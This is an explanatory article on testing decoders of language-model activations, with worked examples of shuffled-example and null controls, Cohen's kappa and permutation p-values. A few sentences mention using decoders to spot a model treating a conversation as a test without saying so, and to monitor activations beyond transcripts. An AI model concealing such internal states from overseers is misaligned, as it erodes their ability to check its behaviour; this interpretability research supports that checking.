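# Shuffled-example and null controls for decoders of model activations

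## How can a decoder score well without reading the activations?

A decoder of model activations takes the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text and turns them into a label, a list of words or a written description that a person can read. Researchers build decoders because a model's output can leave out much of what happens inside it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied models that work out the intermediate steps of an arithmetic question over a row of dots, so someone who reads only the text can't see the working. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a decoder to look for signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without saying so in its output.

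Researchers usually test a decoder by running it on examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. A high count doesn't prove that the decoder works, because it can get answers right in several ways without reading anything about the model's processing, some of which don't need the activation at all. Researchers therefore add controls. A shuffled-example control scores each example's true answer against the decoder's output for a different example. A null control runs the decoder with no activation, or with one that carries no information about the example.

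### What an activation is

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist describes how the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, processes them. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, which each of its 48 layers revises in turn. It then uses the final vector to predict the next token by assigning a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

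The target model is the model whose activations researchers decode. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Layers pass information forward from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the words before it.

The same example input works for every decoder below. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a target model the phrase "players such as LeBron James" and asked a decoder which sport is played. The answer is basketball, a word that isn't in the phrase.

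### How the main decoders work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from activations. To predict an athlete's sport, they would collect the activation at the last token of a few hundred athletes' names, label each activation with the athlete's sport, and fit a weight vector *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ for each sport *k*. Given a new activation *h*, a linear probe then picks the sport with the largest value of *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ. For the activation at "James", a good probe returns "basketball". It can return only the sports used as labels in training. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the target model, so a figure such as 87.8% has no clear meaning without something to compare it with.

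The logit lens needs no training because it reuses the target model's output layer, a matrix *W* that converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. The lens applies *W* to an intermediate vector *h* instead, then uses softmax to rescale the scores into probabilities, *p* = softmax(*W h*), which rank the tokens. At "James", the ranking would probably favour tokens that could come next in the sentence, perhaps "and" or a comma, with "basketball" further down or absent. The lens shows only part of what an activation holds, as nostalgebraist warned from the start.

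Such lists are noisy, and researchers sometimes hand them to a judge, a language model that interprets a decoder's raw output or grades its answers. Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and every dot, subtracted the average across examples, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to a judge. The hidden value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of examples, depending on the model and the task, while the best judge named it in 82–94%. The judge contributes the difference, and a judge has general knowledge of its own. (Brauer and colleagues ran further controls, from which they concluded that the judge was choosing among candidates really present in the list.)

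*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate the activation. The method runs the target model on the text and copies the activation of interest, then runs a model, often the same one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder. One of the paper's prompts is "The capital of X is"; for the athlete it could be "The sport that X plays is". During this second run, the copied activation replaces the vector at X, and the model finishes the sentence. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer.

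*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) makes the same kind of swap but follows the placeholder with a request to repeat or summarize the previous message, so the output is a free-form description such as "a famous basketball player". A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. It may be a copy of the target model.

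Pan and colleagues found the untrained methods brittle because models do not ordinarily receive activations from their middle layers as input. Their remedy, Latent Interpretation Tuning, fine-tunes a copy of the target model on activations paired with questions and answers. In one training example, the target model is told to be a pirate and asked about the colour of the sky, and the verbalizer learns to answer a question about the model's goal with "To sail the Seven Seas." After training on 16,732 data points, the verbalizer answers that the sport is basketball when given the question about the sport and the activations from "players such as LeBron James".

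An activation oracle is a verbalizer fine-tuned on many tasks so that it can answer arbitrary questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples, including yes-or-no classification questions and a task of predicting the words just before or after an activation. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? What sport does this person play?" At each placeholder, the researchers rescale an activation *v* to the length of the vector *h* already there, then add it to *h*: *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖. They report that the oracle often guesses wrongly and tends to answer even when its confidence is low, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

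A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to make the rebuilt vector match the original, so the training needs no supplied questions or correct answers. The output for "James" would be a short passage that might or might not mention basketball.

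### Rival explanations of a high score

Suppose one of these decoders names the right sport for 70 of 100 athletes. Perhaps the target model represents each athlete's sport and the decoder reads it from the activations. There are at least six other explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

One way is to rely on the task prior, meaning what one can guess about the answer from the task alone, before seeing the example. If 60 of the 100 athletes play basketball, a decoder that outputs "basketball" every time scores 60%. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a write-up from the MATS research programme, reports a real case of repeated answers. When asked which number a target model was about to produce, an oracle kept answering "10" and "12" for sums whose answers included −8369 and 2408. The same outputs would have earned some credit on a test set full of small numbers.

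The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. "Which basketball team does this person play for?" reveals the person's sport without any activation. Answer options can leak information too. In the MATS experiments, a language model given four options and little more than a text fragment such as ". Wait" chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That test had only 15 questions, so the difference could be luck. Most trained verbalizers have this problem because a single model receives both the activation and the question. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without access to any question, and another answers from that text.

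A verbalizer may instead draw on its own knowledge. For example, if the activation holds the name LeBron James and nothing about sport, the verbalizer can still supply "basketball" from its own training. Chen and colleagues noticed a mild form of this when their method described an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might have contained only the mountain, and the model might have added the rest by continuing its own sentence. They therefore gave each output word a relevancy score, its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the computation after the activation is swapped in can add information, so a correct completion does not prove that the activation stored all of it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged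 Information?*, produced the effect on purpose. Their verbalizer gave correct facts about invented people, although the target model had learned nothing about them.

Text inversion means recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text. For example, the verbalizer reconstructs "players such as LeBron James" and then answers a question about the phrase, which anyone could do after reading it. The decoder does read the activations in this case, but it recovers only the input text. Pan and colleagues recognized that a verbalizer could recover the words of the pirate instruction this way, so during training they sometimes withheld the activations at those positions. Inversion is a greater concern for activation oracles because, as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out, most of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens.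 Decoders often combine inversion with their own knowledge, for example by recovering LeBron James's name from the activations and already knowing that he plays basketball.

Probes have no general knowledge, but they can memorize. A probe trained on "LeBron James" with the label "basketball" can return that label whenever the name recurs, regardless of what the target model has computed about sport. Belinkov describes a standard check for this, the control task, in which researchers assign labels at random and measure how well the probe learns them.

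Finally, a decoder can score well without reading the activations if the grader accepts vague answers. A judge that accepts "a popular team sport" for a basketball player would have to accept the same answer for a footballer. When the MATS researchers had a judge classify an oracle's responses during reasoning problems, it labeled 49.4% of them vague or generic. One such response was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of many calculations.

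A lenient counting rule can also raise a decoder's score. Li and colleagues explain that evaluations of Patchscopes usually insert the activation at every layer of the verbalizer, one layer at a time, and count the example as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. If each output has probability *p* of being right by luck, and the *n* outputs are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 32, this is about 81%. Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the true inflation is smaller, but it may still be large. For naming an athlete's sport, Li and colleagues report 73% for Patchscopes under the usual rule and 16% when they took the activation from one source layer and inserted it at one place. The two figures also differ in which source layers they cover, so the counting rule may not account for the whole drop.

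### Three claims that a score might support

Reports of decoding results tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the output depends on this particular example. If another athlete's activation replaces LeBron James's, the answer should change to suit the other athlete. Shuffled-example and null controls test only this claim. A decoder that works entirely by text inversion passes both controls, because the activation does supply the name.

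A stronger claim is that the output carries information beyond the input text. Li and colleagues call such information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting the model's internal states but not from outside, for instance by prompting. "Basketball" is a poor candidate because anyone who follows sport can infer it from the name, even though the word doesn't appear in the phrase. A secret that fine-tuning has put into the target model's weights is a much better candidate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only by using information that is in the activations and unavailable from the input.

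Two kinds of control are relevant to this claim. The first gives a model the text and the question but no activation, and checks whether it does as well as the decoder. If it does, the decoder may still have read information from the activation that the text doesn't provide, but this control can't show it. The second keeps the text fixed and changes the target model's state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when three fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different secret word, processed identical text, the decoder gave three different answers, which recovering the text cannot explain.

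The remaining claim is that the target model uses the decoded information. Belinkov treats it as a main limitation of probing that a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property that may play no part in the model's output. Comparing decoder scores cannot show that the model uses the property, however many controls are included. Researchers have to intervene in the target model and see whether its output changes. Brauer and colleagues copied the model's stored internal state at the dots from one addition problem into its run on a second. The answer to the first problem then rose from about 96th to about 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers.

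The information a model uses may also be available without reading its activations. A model that completes a sentence about LeBron James certainly uses his name, but anyone can read that name in the text.

### Two meanings of "prompt-only"

An experiment with a verbalizer involves two prompts. Karvonen and colleagues call the target model's input text the target prompt, and the verbalizer's input text, which includes placeholders and a question, the oracle prompt. A "prompt-only" baseline could therefore use either prompt.

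A question-only baseline gives the decoder only its question or instruction, without the activation or the target model's input. In the athlete example, the decoder receives only "What sport is played?" Its score measures how well it can do from the task prior and the wording of the question alone. A text-only baseline gives a model both the question and the target model's input, which in this example includes "players such as LeBron James". Its score measures how much of the answer follows from the text. Li and colleagues' "zero-shot" baseline is text-only in this sense.

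The choice of "prompt-only" baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a decoder scores 70%, a baseline given only the question scores 20%, and a baseline given the question and the text scores 75%. The decoder beats the first baseline by 50 points but loses to the second. Someone who reported only the first could fairly say that the decoder's output depends on the activation, but would have no grounds for saying that the decoder had found anything beyond what is in the text.

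| Rival explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Task prior | Shuffled-example control; null control |
| Wording of the question | Question-only baseline |
| Decoder's own knowledge | Null control; facts that only the target model, or only the decoder, has learned |
| Text inversion | Text-only baseline; a change in the target model's state with the text fixed |
| A probe that memorizes | Control task with randomly assigned labels |
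| Lenient scoring | Shuffled-example control under the same scoring rule |

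## How does the shuffled-example control work, and what does it measure?

The shuffled-example control scores a decoder's outputs against the wrong examples and measures how far the average score falls. A decoder gets as much credit from guessing based on the task prior, or from a lenient scoring rule, on the wrong example as on the right one, so the drop is the part of the score that depends on matching each output to its own example.

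### The procedure

1. Run the decoder on all *n* examples and keep the outputs.
2. Score each output against the true answer to its own example. The average is the matched score, *M*.
3. Give each example the output from a different one. The reordering must be a derangement, a permutation that leaves nothing in place.
4. Score the borrowed outputs against the original true answers, using the same scoring rule.
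5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh derangements. The average over these runs estimates the shuffled score, *S*.
6. Compare *M* with *S*.

Using a derangement matters most in small test sets. A random permutation leaves one example in place on average, whatever the size of the set, and that example keeps its own output. In a set of 15, about a fifteenth of the matched score therefore carries over into the shuffled score. Researchers can get a derangement by reshuffling until no example stays in place, which takes fewer than three attempts on average. They can also put the examples in random order and give each one the output of the next, with the last taking the output of the first.

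In symbols, let *t*ᵢ be the true answer to example *i*, *d*ᵢ the decoder's output for it, and *s*(*d*, *t*) the score of an output *d* against an answer *t*. Then

*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*d*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

*S* = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σ *s*(*d*ⱼ, *t*ᵢ), summed over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

A random derangement is equally likely to give example *i* the output of any other example, so the average over many derangements approaches *S*. With 500 examples there are 249,500 mismatched pairs, too many for a paid judge to grade. Twenty derangements need only 10,000 judgements and usually give a good estimate of *S*.

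A decoder that always returns the same output *c* scores the same with correct and shuffled pairings. Each *s*(*d*ⱼ, *t*ᵢ) becomes *s*(*c*, *t*ᵢ), which doesn't depend on *j*, so both averages equal (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*c*, *t*ᵢ) and *M* = *S* exactly. This holds for any scoring rule, including a judge that accepts "a popular team sport" for most athletes. Lucky matches under a generous counting rule also roughly cancel in *M* − *S*, because extra attempts are about as likely to match another example's answer as the right one.

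### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

When each output is a single answer and the scoring rule is exact match, nobody needs to shuffle anything to find the chance level. Let *p*(*y*) be the fraction of examples whose true answer is *y*, and *q*(*y*) the fraction for which the decoder outputs *y*. If someone draws a true answer and an output at random from the test set, the probability that both are *y* is *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*). The average score over all *n*² pairs, including each example paired with itself, is therefore

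*A* = Σ *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*), summed over the possible answers.

This is the chance agreement. It differs slightly from *S* because it includes the *n* matched pairs. Exactly, *M* − *S* = (*M* − *A*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), so with 100 examples the two gaps differ by about 1%.

The gap *M* − *A* has a simple interpretation. Let *r*(*y*) be the fraction of examples for which the truth and the output are both *y*. The matched score is the sum of the *r*(*y*), so

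*M* − *A* = Σ [*r*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*)].

Each bracket is a covariance. It is positive if the decoder outputs *y* more often when *y* is true than it does overall. For "basketball", it measures how much the decoder's tendency to output "basketball" depends on whether the athlete plays basketball.

Dividing the gap by the largest value it could take gives Cohen's kappa, which researchers more often use to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories:

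κ = (*M* − *A*)/(1 − *A*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It is negative if the decoder does worse than chance.

Suppose 60 of 100 athletes play basketball, and a decoder answers "Does this person play basketball?" with "yes" 90 times. It gets 62 right:

| | Decoder outputs "yes" | Decoder outputs "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays basketball | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Doesn't play basketball | 34 | 6 | 40 |
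| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The covariance is 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02 for "yes" and 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 for "no". These add up to 0.04, the gap between the decoder's 62% accuracy and the 58% expected by chance. Kappa is 0.04/0.42, or about 0.095. Only four points of the decoder's accuracy come from telling athletes apart, although it scores 12 points above a coin toss.

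Answering "yes" so often also limits how well the decoder could do. With 90 outputs of "yes" and only 60 basketball players, it must be wrong at least 30 times, so its accuracy can't exceed 70% and its kappa can't exceed 0.29.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, which makes it a poor way to compare decoders on different test sets. A decoder that is right on 90% of the "yes" examples and 90% of the "no" examples has a kappa of 0.8 if half of the true answers are "yes", but about 0.43 if only 5% are. It is therefore better to report *M*, *S* and their difference along with kappa.

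A gap of zero between *M* and *S* means that the decoder gains no correct answers from the pairing, but the decoder may still be using the activation. A decoder that answers "no" for every basketball player and "yes" for everyone else gets every answer wrong, even though its output depends entirely on the example. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its kappa would be −1. Less consistent errors of this kind can offset correct answers elsewhere and leave *M* equal to *S*.

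### What to swap

Scoring one example against another's finished output takes little compute because it needs no new runs of the decoder. It is also sound if the decoder receives nothing about the example except the activation. For instance, the judge that Brauer and colleagues used on models computing over dots did not see the original question, and they report a shuffled baseline of about 1%.

Most verbalizers also receive a question, and some receive part of the target model's input. Swapping finished outputs then swaps the influence of both that text and the activation. Suppose a test set asks which sport each of 100 athletes plays and which continent each of 100 countries is on. A decoder that ignores every activation answers "basketball" to all the sport questions and "Africa" to all the continent questions. It is right for 60 athletes and 40 countries, so its matched score is 50%.

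When the outputs are shuffled at random, about half of the athletes receive "Africa" and about half of the countries receive "basketball", so the score falls to about 25%. Kappa is 0.33, far higher than the 0.095 of the decoder that did tell a few athletes apart. The score falls only because shuffling moves outputs from one question to another.

The remedy is to swap only the activation and run the decoder again. Suppose the decoder's output is *D*(*h*, *x*), where *h* is the activation and *x* is all its other inputs. The matched run uses *D*(*h*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ). The shuffled run uses *D*(*h*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ), with the activation taken from another example, and is still scored against *t*ᵢ. If the decoder ignores *h*, the two outputs are identical for every example, so the matched and shuffled scores are equal, with *M* = *S* = 50%.

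The control should change only the activation. The question, the answer options and their order, any list of candidates, the layer number in the prompt, the judge's instructions, the random sampling settings and the number of placeholders should all stay the same. A verbalizer that receives one activation per token can infer the text's length from the number of placeholders alone, so a borrowed set should contain as many activations as the original. If any of these things changes along with the activation, it's impossible to say which change lowered the score.

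### State swaps with fixed candidates

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports a clean version of the activation-only swap. Its decoder, Concept Lens, is designed to find concepts that take more than one token to write, which a logit lens can show only in fragments. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The target model has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon", and the decoder's task is to find "black hole" in the model's activations.

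Concept Lens first proposes candidates by asking the target model to complete phrases from likely opening tokens such as "black", with the original prompt in view. It then builds a vector for each candidate. It puts the candidate into a fixed sentence that ends with an unrelated fact about Paris, collects the model's activations over the words of that fact, subtracts the usual background and takes a weighted average. Finally, it converts this vector and the activation under study to their expected effects on the model's final layer, and scores the candidate by how closely the two match in direction.

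Shuffling finished outputs would reveal very little, because the proposal stage reads the prompt. Candidates proposed for the black-hole prompt would rarely include the right concept for another prompt, even if the scoring stage ignored the activation. Gong and colleagues therefore paired prompts that ask for the same property of two different concepts, merged each pair's candidate lists, and kept the merged list and all the candidate vectors fixed. They then scored the list twice for each prompt, once with its own activation and once with its partner's. The results below give the percentage of prompts for which the right concept ranked among the top ten candidates.

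| Target model | Pairs | Own activation | Partner's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204 | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 131 | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 124 | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 204 | 61.0% | 4.2% |

Only the activation changed between the two columns, so changing it must have caused the drop. This is strong evidence that the scoring stage depends on the example, but weaker evidence that Concept Lens can name the concept, because even with the right activation, the correct concept came first in only 5–13% of cases.

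Gong and colleagues also made two choices that favoured the method. They kept only the pairs in which each list already contained its own target, between 98 and 204 of the benchmark's 1,200 pairs, and for each model they chose a layer that had given a clear signal in preliminary runs. They applied both choices equally to the matched and swapped runs, so neither can explain the drop, but the matched scores are probably higher than a user would get on new prompts.

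All five swapped scores are below 20%, which is lower than chance. Each prompt contributed at most 25 candidates, so a merged list had at most 50, and a random ordering would put the right concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The scores are probably this low because the partner's activation favours the partner's own concept and its neighbours, which push the right one down. The gap between *M* and *S* therefore combines the benefit of the right activation with the harm done by the wrong one. A null control can help separate these two effects.

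For a second score from the same experiment, Gong and colleagues compared only the two concepts in each pair and counted how often the activation favoured the right one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 98.3% of the time with a prompt's own activation and 1.7% of the time with its partner's. The two figures add up to 100% because they come from the same comparisons. If the partner's activation favours the partner's concept, that counts as a success in the matched run and a failure in the swapped one. Any accurate method would show a similarly large drop, so the swapped figure adds no information to the matched one.

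They also count the pairs in which the method picked the right concept for both activations. A method that ignores the activation picks the same concept both times, so it gets exactly one right and its pair score is zero. The pair scores ranged from 85.5% to 98.5%.

### Choosing the partner

A random partner usually differs from the original example in many ways, which may include topic, length, language, question and answer. A decoder can beat the shuffled score by detecting any of these differences, even one that has little to do with the property it is supposed to read.

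In a variant of the athlete and country example, the decoder gets the same question every time, "What word comes next?" Half of the texts end with "plays the sport of" and half with "lies on the continent of". The decoder detects from the activation only whether the text is about sport or geography. It answers "basketball" or "Africa" to match and scores 50%, as before. When random pairs of examples exchange activations, its shuffled score is about 25%. If athletes exchange activations only with other athletes, and countries only with other countries, the shuffled score is also 50%, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores disappears.

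The random shuffle shows that the decoder's output depends on the activation, and the matched shuffle shows that the decoder can't tell one athlete from another. A researcher who wants to claim that a decoder identifies an athlete's sport needs partners who are also athletes. In general, the partner should share whatever the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation, such as topic, text length or type of answer, but the answer itself should be free to differ. If matching goes so far that every partner plays the same sport as the original athlete, even a perfect decoder scores the same before and after the shuffle.

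Gong and colleagues also tested closer partners, pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". They found 37 such pairs, and their method got both members right in 26 (about 70%) for Qwen3.6-27B and 25 (about 68%) for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 95.9% and 89.7% on the broader set of pairs at the same layers. The comparison is rough because the broader set had passed a filter for good candidate lists and 37 pairs is a small sample. Still, the drop of more than 20 points suggests that some of the earlier success came from easy contrasts.

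They also ran a different shuffle on the same pairs, keeping the activations unchanged but assigning the candidate vectors to the wrong concepts. In the three smaller models, the number of pairs with both answers right fell from 19–26 to 4–6. Shuffling the vectors tests whether each one represents its own concept, while swapping activations tests whether the readout depends on the example.

A shuffled output can also be correct because two examples have the same true answer. In the yes-or-no example above, a derangement often gives a basketball player the output from another basketball player, and "yes" is correct for both. If half of the true answers are "yes", even a perfect decoder has a shuffled score of about 50%. Some researchers may want to avoid this by choosing only partners with a different true answer, but that changes what the gap means.

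Under this rule, the basketball players in the earlier table receive outputs only from the 40 athletes who don't play it, and 34 of those 40 outputs are "yes". The others receive outputs only from the 60 basketball players, and 4 of those outputs are "no". The shuffled score is 0.6 × 34/40 + 0.4 × 4/60, or about 54%. The gap grows from 4 points to 8, although the decoder is the same. On yes-or-no questions, an output taken from a partner with the opposite answer is right exactly when the decoder was wrong about that partner, so this version only measures the decoder's errors again. Choosing partners without the restriction gives the chance level used to calculate kappa.

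### When the matched score is near zero

Shuffling can lower a score only if the score starts above its floor. Zhang and Xin (2026) ran into this limit in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. Their experiment has the same structure as a decoder experiment, although they did not build a decoder, because one model has to use another's activations. They took activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, translated them with a linear map, and inserted them into the larger Pythia-410M while it answered multi-step reasoning questions. The translation was excellent by an offline measure, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 between translated and native activations after scaling.

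Zhang and Xin tested 396 examples and counted an answer as correct if the right word or phrase appeared in the output. They always gave the receiving model the full text of each question. They replaced its activations at one layer in every condition below except the run without any insertion.

| Activations at the insertion layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The receiver's own, with no insertion | 8.84% |
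| The receiver's own, removed and reinserted | 8.84% |
| Translated, from the same example | 0.25% |
| Translated, from the same example, rescaled to normal length | 0.76% |
| Translated, from another example | 0.52% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.00% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |

Zhang and Xin swapped activations only between prompts of the same length, because the two sequences of activations had to be equally long. Thirteen prompts had no partner, so they kept their own activations in the ordinary shuffle, a problem that a derangement prevents. The ordinary shuffle scored 0.59%. The table gives the result of a stricter version, which dropped these 13 prompts and used the other 383.

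Zhang and Xin's figures don't support their interpretation of the low shuffled scores, which is that the remaining signal depends on pairing each translated activation with its own example. The correct pairing got one answer right out of 396 (0.25%), or three after rescaling (0.76%). The strict shuffle scored the equivalent of two out of 383. A difference of one or two answers is too small to show whether the pairing matters, and the correct pairing's score was already too close to zero for shuffling to lower it measurably.

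The random vectors are a null control, and they have the same limited room to show a difference. They do show on their own that inserting vectors of normal length is not enough to produce correct answers. Reinserting native activations is more useful. The result exactly matched the run without insertion, so the insertion procedure itself did not destroy the answers. A decoder study can run a comparable check by testing the decoder on a few examples whose answers are certain to be present in the activation. If the decoder fails on those too, a zero gap provides little evidence about harder cases.

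A gentler method, which added a small amount of the translated vector to the receiver's own activation, scored 9.26%. The table's first row shows that the receiver scored 8.84% from the question alone. The improvement was therefore 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to +1.26. Because that interval includes zero, the result does not establish that the vector communicated anything useful.

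### Could the gap be luck?

A decoder that ignores the activation can still produce a nonzero gap, because if its answers vary at random, some will match the right examples by chance. A permutation test measures how often this would happen. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) uses such a test to check whether a classifier has found a real connection between data and labels, by permuting the labels to see what scores arise without one. For a trained probe, permuting the labels can mean retraining it, whereas the shuffled-example control leaves the decoder unchanged.

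For a finished decoder, the test starts from the hypothesis that the outputs have no connection with the examples. The researcher shuffles the outputs *B* times and counts the number of shuffles, *b*, that score at least as high as the real pairing. The *p*-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The extra 1 stands for the real pairing. If the hypothesis is true, the real pairing is one more random arrangement, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 arrangements. The chance that it ranks in the top *k* is therefore *k*/(*B* + 1). Counting ties as part of *b* keeps the p-value from being too small when there are few possible answers and many shuffles give the same score.

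For the decoder that scored 62% on 100 athletes, about 154 of 999 shuffles would do at least as well, which gives *p* = 155/1000, or about 0.16, so the four-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 athletes in the same proportions, the *p*-value would be below 0.0001. The larger test set would make it nearly certain that the decoder can tell athletes apart a little, but kappa would still be 0.095 because the decoder would be no better at it.

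The extra 1 is necessary, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Without it, the p-value would be *b*/*B*, the observed fraction of shuffles that did as well. That fraction can be zero, although no finite number of shuffles can show that an event is impossible. It also produces too many false alarms. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who uses *b*/*B* would reject a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

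The error is more serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, in which about 30 genes would get a *p*-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. The usual corrections for multiple testing multiply each *p*-value by some number, so a zero stays zero. Decoder studies can easily have the same problem, since testing a decoder separately at 60 layers and 100 token positions means 6,000 tests. With 1,000 shuffles each, about six would give a false zero.

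With the correct formula, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 19 shuffles can reach 0.05 and 999 can reach 0.001. Few shuffles make a real effect harder to detect but don't cause false alarms. They are therefore useful when each shuffle requires new decoder runs, as it does if the shuffle moves only the activations. For 200 examples, 19 shuffles take 3,800 runs and 999 take almost 200,000.

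The shuffles for a *p*-value should be ordinary random permutations rather than derangements, which leave no example in place. The standard proof requires the permutations to form a group, meaning that the set includes the permutation that moves nothing and that applying any two members in succession gives another member. Derangements meet neither condition. With two examples, for instance, swapping them is a derangement, but swapping them twice returns both to their original places. *Exact testing with random permutations* criticizes Phipson and Smyth's proofs for omitting the group requirement, but confirms that the formula is valid for a group.

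*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a way around the restriction by proving that a modified *p*-value remains valid for any set of permutations, drawn with any probabilities. The difference is probably too small to matter in a large test set. But it is easier to estimate *S* with derangements and calculate *p* with ordinary permutations.

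The standard test can use matched partners. Free shuffles within each topic form a group, as long as examples may stay in place. For paired examples, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members.

### Examples that are not independent

Permutation tests assume that the shuffled items are independent. Phipson and Smyth warn against shuffling genes, which tend to vary together, and recommend shuffling the biological samples instead. Test sets for decoders often break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one text, several token positions from one sentence, or several paraphrases of one prompt.

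Suppose the 1,000 rows in the larger test come from the original 100 athletes, with ten paraphrases for each athlete that give the decoder almost the same activation and lead to the same output. Shuffling the rows one by one gives a *p*-value below 0.0001, but it should be about 0.16 because the data still cover only 100 athletes. The *p*-value is too small because shuffling breaks up the groups of ten, so the shuffled scores vary much less than the real score would from one sample of athletes to another.

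The researcher can avoid this by shuffling related examples as a block. All ten outputs for one athlete then go to another athlete, leaving 100 items to shuffle instead of 1,000. If the blocks differ in size, it may be simpler to average the results for each athlete or keep one example from each block. Duplicates also distort *S*. When one paraphrase about LeBron James is given the output from another, that output is right because the two examples are effectively the same, so partners should come from different blocks.

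Repeated runs of one experiment raise the same problem. Zhang and Xin ran most of their conditions with three random seeds on the same 396 questions and pooled the results into 1,188 comparisons to compute confidence intervals. The three results for each question are unlikely to be independent, because a question that is easy for the receiver under one seed tends to be easy under the others, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for the gentler method already included zero and would still include it if widened.

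## What would the decoder score by guessing?

A decoder usually scores lower on shuffled activations than a good guesser would, because it gives the answer for the example each activation came from. Suppose 60 of 100 athletes play basketball, and a decoder answers "Does this person play basketball?" perfectly when given the right activations. After shuffling, a basketball player has about a 60% chance of getting a "yes", and anyone else has about a 40% chance of getting a "no". The shuffled score is therefore about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while guessing "yes" every time scores 60%.

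### The best constant guess

With exact-match scoring, the best constant guess is the most common answer, which scores the largest of the frequencies *p*(*y*). No decoder's chance agreement, Σ *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*), can exceed this score, because it is an average of the answer frequencies, weighted by how often the decoder gives each answer, *q*(*y*). The two are equal if the decoder always gives the most common answer or if all the answers are equally common.

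The decoder that said "yes" for 90 of the 100 athletes scored 62%, four points above its chance agreement but only two above the constant guess. Another decoder might say "yes" for 34 of the 60 basketball players and 16 of the 40 others. It would score 58%, eight points above its chance agreement of 50%, so its answers depend more on the athlete than the first decoder's do, even though a constant "yes" would score higher. This makes it a poor choice for getting correct answers, but its result is still worth taking seriously when testing whether the activations contain any information about basketball.

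Researchers sometimes rescale scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, for example with (*M* − *G*)/(1 − *G*), where *M* is the decoder's score and *G* is the score from guessing. The result depends heavily on the choice of *G*. For the decoder that scored 62%, it is 0.24 if *G* is a coin toss, 0.095 if *G* is chance agreement, and 0.05 if *G* is the best constant guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-adjusted score for each oracle on its test suite, AObench. The paper's changes to training raised that score from 0.244 to 0.435. To compare such a score with one from another benchmark, a reader would need to know the chance level used for each test.

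If a test set mixes several questions, the guesser should have a separate constant answer for each. In the earlier set of 100 athletes and 100 countries, answering "basketball" for every example scores 30%, but answering "basketball" for the athletes and "Africa" for the countries scores 50%.

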